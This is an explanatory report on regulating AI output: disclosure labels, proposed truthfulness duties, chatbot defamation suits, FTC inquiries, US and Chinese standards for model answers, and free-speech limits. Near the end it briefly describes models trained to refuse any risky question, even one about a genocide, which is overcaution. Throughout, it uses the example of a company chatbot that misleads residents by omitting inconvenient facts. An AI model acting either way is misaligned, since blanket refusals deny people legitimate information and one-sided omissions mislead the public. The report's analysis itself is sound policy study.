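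The comparison suggests that "This answer comes from the bottling company" would help the resident more than "This answer comes from an AI", but it doesn't show how much more. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced sales, although they revealed a commercial interest. Party loyalty may make people resist in a way that a seller's interest does not, and a local dispute over water could resemble either case. Even with the strongest political warning, ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect.

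#### What people infer when there is no label

Labels may also affect items that don't have them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines and not others. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they did when no headline had a warning, presumably because they thought someone had checked them.

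The experiment tested warnings about truth, so it doesn't establish that AI labels have the same side effect. But if readers treat unlabelled items as human work, they will often be wrong. Suppose a voter sees 100 political videos, half of them made with AI, and 70% of the AI videos have no label, roughly the share in the US midterms. Of the 85 unlabelled videos she sees, 35 used AI. The chance that a video used AI is therefore 41% if it has no label, compared with 50% across all the videos.

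Pennycook and colleagues also found that when they marked some true headlines as verified, the advantage for unmarked false ones disappeared and even slightly reversed. Signed records from cameras could work similarly for photographs by marking authentic ones.

### Labels for investigators and regulators

Supporters of disclosure can reply that it also serves researchers and platforms. Researchers who count AI-made political ads rely partly on disclaimers to find them. The European Commission also expects machine-readable marks to help the largest platforms detect AI content and assess risks to elections, as another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires. Marks can serve both purposes even if no voter notices them. Limiting text detection to specialists is also easier to defend if disclosure is meant to help them than if it is meant to inform the public.

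A labelling duty is also simple to enforce, because regulators can fine a campaign for an unlabelled deepfake without proving that the campaign meant to deceive anyone or that voters believed the deepfake. Evans and colleagues made a similar case for judging an AI system's statements instead of the harm they cause.

This reply is convincing for images and video from campaigns that operate openly, but weaker for covert operations, whose operators can use open models and ignore the rules. A rise in labelled ads is also hard to interpret, because campaigns may be using AI more or disclosing it more often. Researchers would need an independent way of finding unlabelled AI ads to tell which.

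Labels may indirectly make false claims less common in published articles. If readers trust labelled headlines less, a publisher has a reason to avoid the label by using the exception for reviewed text and paying someone to check the facts. The exception also requires someone to be publicly responsible for the text. A reporter who noticed that the company's article omitted the dry wells would know whom to contact, although the company would have broken no rule by leaving them out.

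## Can a government require truthful AI without deciding what is true?

The labelling laws would not change any of the three groundwater answers, because they concern only how a text was produced. A government could instead hold companies responsible for the content of their models' answers. It would then need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and critics fear that it would end up deciding which opinions a chatbot may express.

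### The case for a duty

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) proposes a duty to minimise "careless speech". A model's answer to a factual question is careless speech if an average user would reasonably take it as true and it has at least one of these faults: it contains a false statement, relies on one school of thought where several exist, gives no sign of uncertainty, cites nothing, or misreports its sources. An answer that lacks vital context also counts, even if every statement in it is correct. The bottling company's answer is careless speech for this reason, although it would pass both a fact-check and Evans and colleagues' test for negligent falsehoods.

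Careless speech doesn't require an intent to deceive. Models tend to repeat whatever appears most often in their training data, and people who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer confident ones. Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious fabrications than about small errors that only an expert would notice. Each error does little harm, but people publish the text and developers train new models on it. Their example of how this could happen is the Scots-language Wikipedia, much of which an American teenager wrote by looking up English words one at a time in a dictionary. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write in Scots in 2024, it produced accented English instead.

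They then searched EU law for existing duties to tell the truth. They found several, but none that clearly covers a general-purpose chatbot.

| Field | Existing duty | Obstacle to applying it to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Provide reliable, accurate information | The provider would have to count as a journalist |
| Advertising | Don't mislead consumers about products | It binds the advertiser, whatever tool wrote the ad |
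| Research | Be honest and respect evidence | Some of the rules aren't binding, and the provider may not count as a researcher |
| Archives and libraries | Keep accurate records | National laws would have to be extended |
| Online platforms | Act against illegal content; the largest must also address disinformation | A model creates content instead of hosting it |
| Product liability | Compensate for injury, damage to property or lost data | Being misinformed isn't on the list |

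People have no general right not to be misinformed. The European Court of Human Rights has declined to judge historical truth and sees its role as letting competing views be heard.

The proposed duty would cover developers of general models and companies that build products on them, including the bottling company. They would have to make their models' output match established facts more closely, draw on a representative range of sources, report publicly on how they did this, and consult local people on contentious topics. Wachter and colleagues insist that no body, public or private, should decide alone what is true.

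A regulator could check much of this without ruling on any answer. For example, it could ask whether the bottling company had consulted well owners as well as its own employees. But a company can consult people and then ignore what they say. The proposal also sets no error rate or penalty, and Wachter and colleagues accept that reasonable people may disagree about whether a given answer is careless. The duty they propose is broad enough to cover the missing wells, but its breadth would also make it hard to enforce.

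### Suing over a false answer

Courts already decide whether particular statements are false under defamation law, which protects reputations. In the US, a plaintiff must show that a false and damaging statement of fact reached somebody else, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm followed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A model has no state of mind that a court can examine, so these cases depend on what the company's staff knew.

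By December 2025, most American suits over chatbot statements had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement. Some of the cases below have since gone further, but no American court has held an AI company liable in any of them.

| Case | The alleged falsehood | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | That Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
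| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | That Robby Starbuck, an activist, had a criminal record and faced accusations of rape | The court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | That James Keene, an author, was serving a life sentence | Part of the case is going ahead |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | That the state's attorney general had sued the company | Back in state court since January 2026 |
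| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | That they tricked people into paid subscriptions | Preliminary injunction against Google in May 2026 |

In the Delaware case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) did not find that Google had defamed anyone. At that stage Starbuck had to show only that he could possibly win. He listed 22 statements from August to October 2025, all made after he had written twice to Google's legal department. As evidence of how far such statements had spread, he cited a response from Google's own AI, which said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't call the system a habitual fabricator and also rely on its output. Adams replied that the figure might be true and left it to be tested with evidence.

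Wolf River's case may be easier to prove because the company can point to a specific loss. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading about the invented lawsuit, and that the company is seeking more than $100 million. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the company Google searches had put them off.

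#### Does a warning protect the company?

AI companies have relied heavily on warnings that their products make mistakes. Such warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, where the court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact in the circumstances. Google made a similar argument in its January brief in the Keene case, which concerns AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Mealey's *Google*, 2026). A judge let part of that case proceed in September. Keene's amended complaint alleges that false statements continued into that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

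The Munich court rejected the argument, reasoning that an AI Overview looks like a complete answer and that casual readers have no reason to check it against the links, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The experiment on economic misconceptions supports the court's view of readers, since a general caution about biased AI had no detectable effect. If a standard warning were enough, any company could avoid liability by adding one.

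The court also refused to treat Google as a mere host of other people's content. Some of the claims about the publishers did not appear on any of the pages the Overview cited, so the publishers had nobody else to sue. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management.

In both Munich and Delaware, it mattered that someone had told Google about the problem. The publishers complained twice in early February 2026, and a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2013, in a case where Google's autocomplete had linked a businessman's name with "fraud" and "Scientology". Wachter and colleagues note that the court expected Google to act once it knew of a violation and to prevent similar ones, but not to screen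 every suggestion in advance.

These cases show that a court can judge a machine's statement without an official list of truths. The court needs only evidence about one claim, such as whether the attorney general of Minnesota ever sued Wolf River. But defamation law covers only statements that damage somebody's reputation. The Yes campaign's treasurer could sue if the bottling company's bot falsely accused her of theft, but nobody could sue over the sentence "No household well has run dry in years", or over an answer that doesn't mention the wells.

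### Consumer protection and professional duties

Consumer law covers some falsehoods that defamation law doesn't. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a misleading omission can count as deceptive. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it had been only 53% accurate in testing. Companies therefore have to deliver the accuracy they promise, so they are safer promising little and have a reason not to publish an error rate.

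In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These reports don't identify any practice that the FTC considers deceptive, or indicate whether the inquiry covers false answers. An investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law.

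People harmed by bad advice can also sue. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. As in a defamation case, a court would have to decide only whether the particular advice was wrong and caused the harm alleged.

Professional rules mostly bind the person who uses the model. An advertiser who publishes a chatbot's false description of a water filter is as responsible as if she had written it. Wachter and colleagues think professional duties can pass most easily to companies whose product does a professional's job, such as a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. These rules are easier to write because each profession already has standards for good evidence, whereas no profession has such standards for advising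 people on how to vote.

### Two governments that set standards for answers

The US and China have set general standards for what models may say, rather than addressing only individual falsehoods. The American rules apply to models the federal government buys, while the Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models don't favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

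In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works, and to give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can request more detail, including test results, but the guidance sets no standard test or minimum score. An agency can end the contract of a vendor that doesn't comply, and under the order, it must charge that vendor for removing the model.

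China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or harms the country's image. A draft required all output to be true and accurate. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, probably because no developer could have met the stricter rule.

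Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, describes the tests:

1. The developer compiles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks concern core socialist values. Only two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers as such, and those apply to services with special needs, such as medical information.
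2. Testers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. From a separate list of questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
4. From a list of questions that it should answer, including some on China's political system and history, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The last rule requires a model to discuss politics acceptably, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid the subject altogether.

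| | US purchasing order | China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China |
| Main standard | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Core socialist values, with measures to improve accuracy |
| How officials check | Vendors' documents and users' complaints | Tests with set pass marks, then registration |
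| Main penalty | Loss of the contract | No permission to launch, or suspension |

The American order is much less coercive. A company can refuse its terms and still sell to everyone else, and the US has nothing like China's list of forbidden political content. But the order's checks also provide less evidence of accuracy, because a vendor could comply with the paperwork without anyone measuring how often its model is wrong. China's tests don't establish accuracy either, since a model could pass nearly all of them and still give false answers that officials don't object to.

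One clause in the order would help the resident, because it lets a developer build a political judgement into a model only if the user asked for it or can readily find out about it. Vendors can comply by disclosing the system prompt. If the county bought a chatbot to answer residents' questions about the measure, it could copy this clause into the contract, and officials would not have to decide whether the cap was a good idea. However, the clause would bind only the county's own supplier, so the bottling company could still hide its prompt.

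### The limits that free speech sets

In the US, a general ban on false statements would almost certainly be unconstitutional. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Lies can still be illegal when they cause specific harm, as in fraud, perjury and defamation.

The same principle has been an obstacle to laws against election deepfakes. *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026. Most require a disclaimer, but some prohibit deceptive synthetic media or let the person depicted sue.

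California went beyond requiring a disclaimer and banned materially deceptive AI content about candidates in the months before an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a fake Kamala Harris voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In October 2024 federal judge John Mendez blocked most of it, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He reasoned that people could answer a misleading video with their own speech, and that existing laws, including defamation, already covered the worst cases. The law exempted parody only if it carried a label, and in Kohls's video the label would have filled the whole screen. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. He also struck down a related law that made large platforms remove such content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal rule that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

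Federal courts have since ruled against similar laws in Hawaii and, in September 2026, Montana. Mills describes the Montana ruling as narrow and says that the Hawaii law fell because it had no exemption for satire. All three rulings came from trial courts, so they don't bind courts in other states, and many similar laws remain in force. The rulings leave room for narrower laws, but suggest that a state can't ban a false political video just because it might mislead voters.

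These laws restricted what people could publish. It is less clear whether a model's own answers have the same protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform's choices about which posts to display are protected speech, and a developer could argue that post-training involves similar choices. But in 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Security Management reports that the Munich court went further and held that statements in an AI Overview have no free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them.

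### The objection to an official judge of truth

Evans and colleagues recognised that official judges of truth could misuse their power or entrench honest mistakes. A government could appoint allies as judges, and a large company could influence them through lobbying or lawsuits. Suppose a county's engineers mistakenly report that the water table recovers every winter, and an adjudicator treats their report as the truth. A chatbot that cited a farmer's more accurate measurements would then break the rules, and developers would train it to stop citing them. The error would become harder to discover because fewer people would hear the evidence against it.

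The Chinese rules show that this danger is real. The same tests cover accuracy and enforce political loyalty, and the technical document defines inaccurate content partly as content that conflicts with mainstream understanding. The American order is milder. It calls for neutrality but uses one side's ideas as its example of dogma, and the officials who judge compliance work for the president who chose that example. A later president could choose a different example without changing the rest of the order.

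Private lawsuits can also influence what counts as neutral. Before suing Google, Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal (2026), under a settlement that made him an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. Starbuck had good reason to complain about the false accusation, but he is an activist, and having a valid complaint doesn't make him a neutral judge of political balance.

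Supporters of truthfulness standards offer four main replies, several of which come from Evans and colleagues.

A government could punish only egregious falsehoods. This works well when an independent court applies the rule. Court records show whether someone has been sued or convicted of a crime, for example, and an appeal can correct a judge's error. The rule also prevents much of the damage from adjudicators' honest mistakes, since they would have to leave unclear cases like the dispute over the water table alone. But it does little against a government that controls the judges, because they can call any unwelcome statement egregious.

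If a government allows several certifiers, a mistaken or biased one matters less because companies and users can go to another. This doesn't help if they all apply one government's standard. In China, developers can run the tests themselves or hire someone else to do it, but every tester looks for the same forbidden content. In the US, many agencies assess vendors, but they all do so under the same order. The certifiers would need to set their own standards and owe their jobs to different people. Even then, companies could choose the most lenient one.

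If rulings don't set binding precedent, each applies only to the evidence in its own case, and new evidence can change the result next time. The German injunction works somewhat like this, because Google can ask the court to lift it if the facts change. This makes official errors easier to correct, but a developer that can't predict the next ruling may train its model to refuse any question that might cause trouble. Wachter and colleagues warn that such refusals can distort history, for example if a model won't discuss a genocide.

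**A government could bind AI systems but not people.** Under such a rule, the farmer could still publish his measurements and Kohls could still post his parody, even if a chatbot couldn't endorse either. This avoids the main problem with the deepfake laws. The approach has succeeded in Munich, at least for now, but American courts haven't settled whether it would work in the United States. Such a rule also protects less than it seems to. A government that controlled the few assistants many people rely on for information could hide a fact from most of the public without silencing anyone. Many people also write with these models, and a rule that applied to every sentence a model produced would restrict what they could say with its help.

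The first reply is the strongest, provided that the judges are independent and have to give reasons based on evidence. The other three (self-testing, case-by-case decisions and rules that bind only AI) can limit the damage from a bad ruling, but none of them prevents capture, because China's system is compatible with all three.

A government can therefore require truthful AI without deciding what is true in general, but someone still has to decide whether particular statements are false. That is feasible for the claim that no household well has run dry, but much harder for an answer that doesn't mention the wells. For such an answer, the least dangerous rule is probably to make the company disclose its instructions to the bot, so that residents can see what the company wanted them to think.
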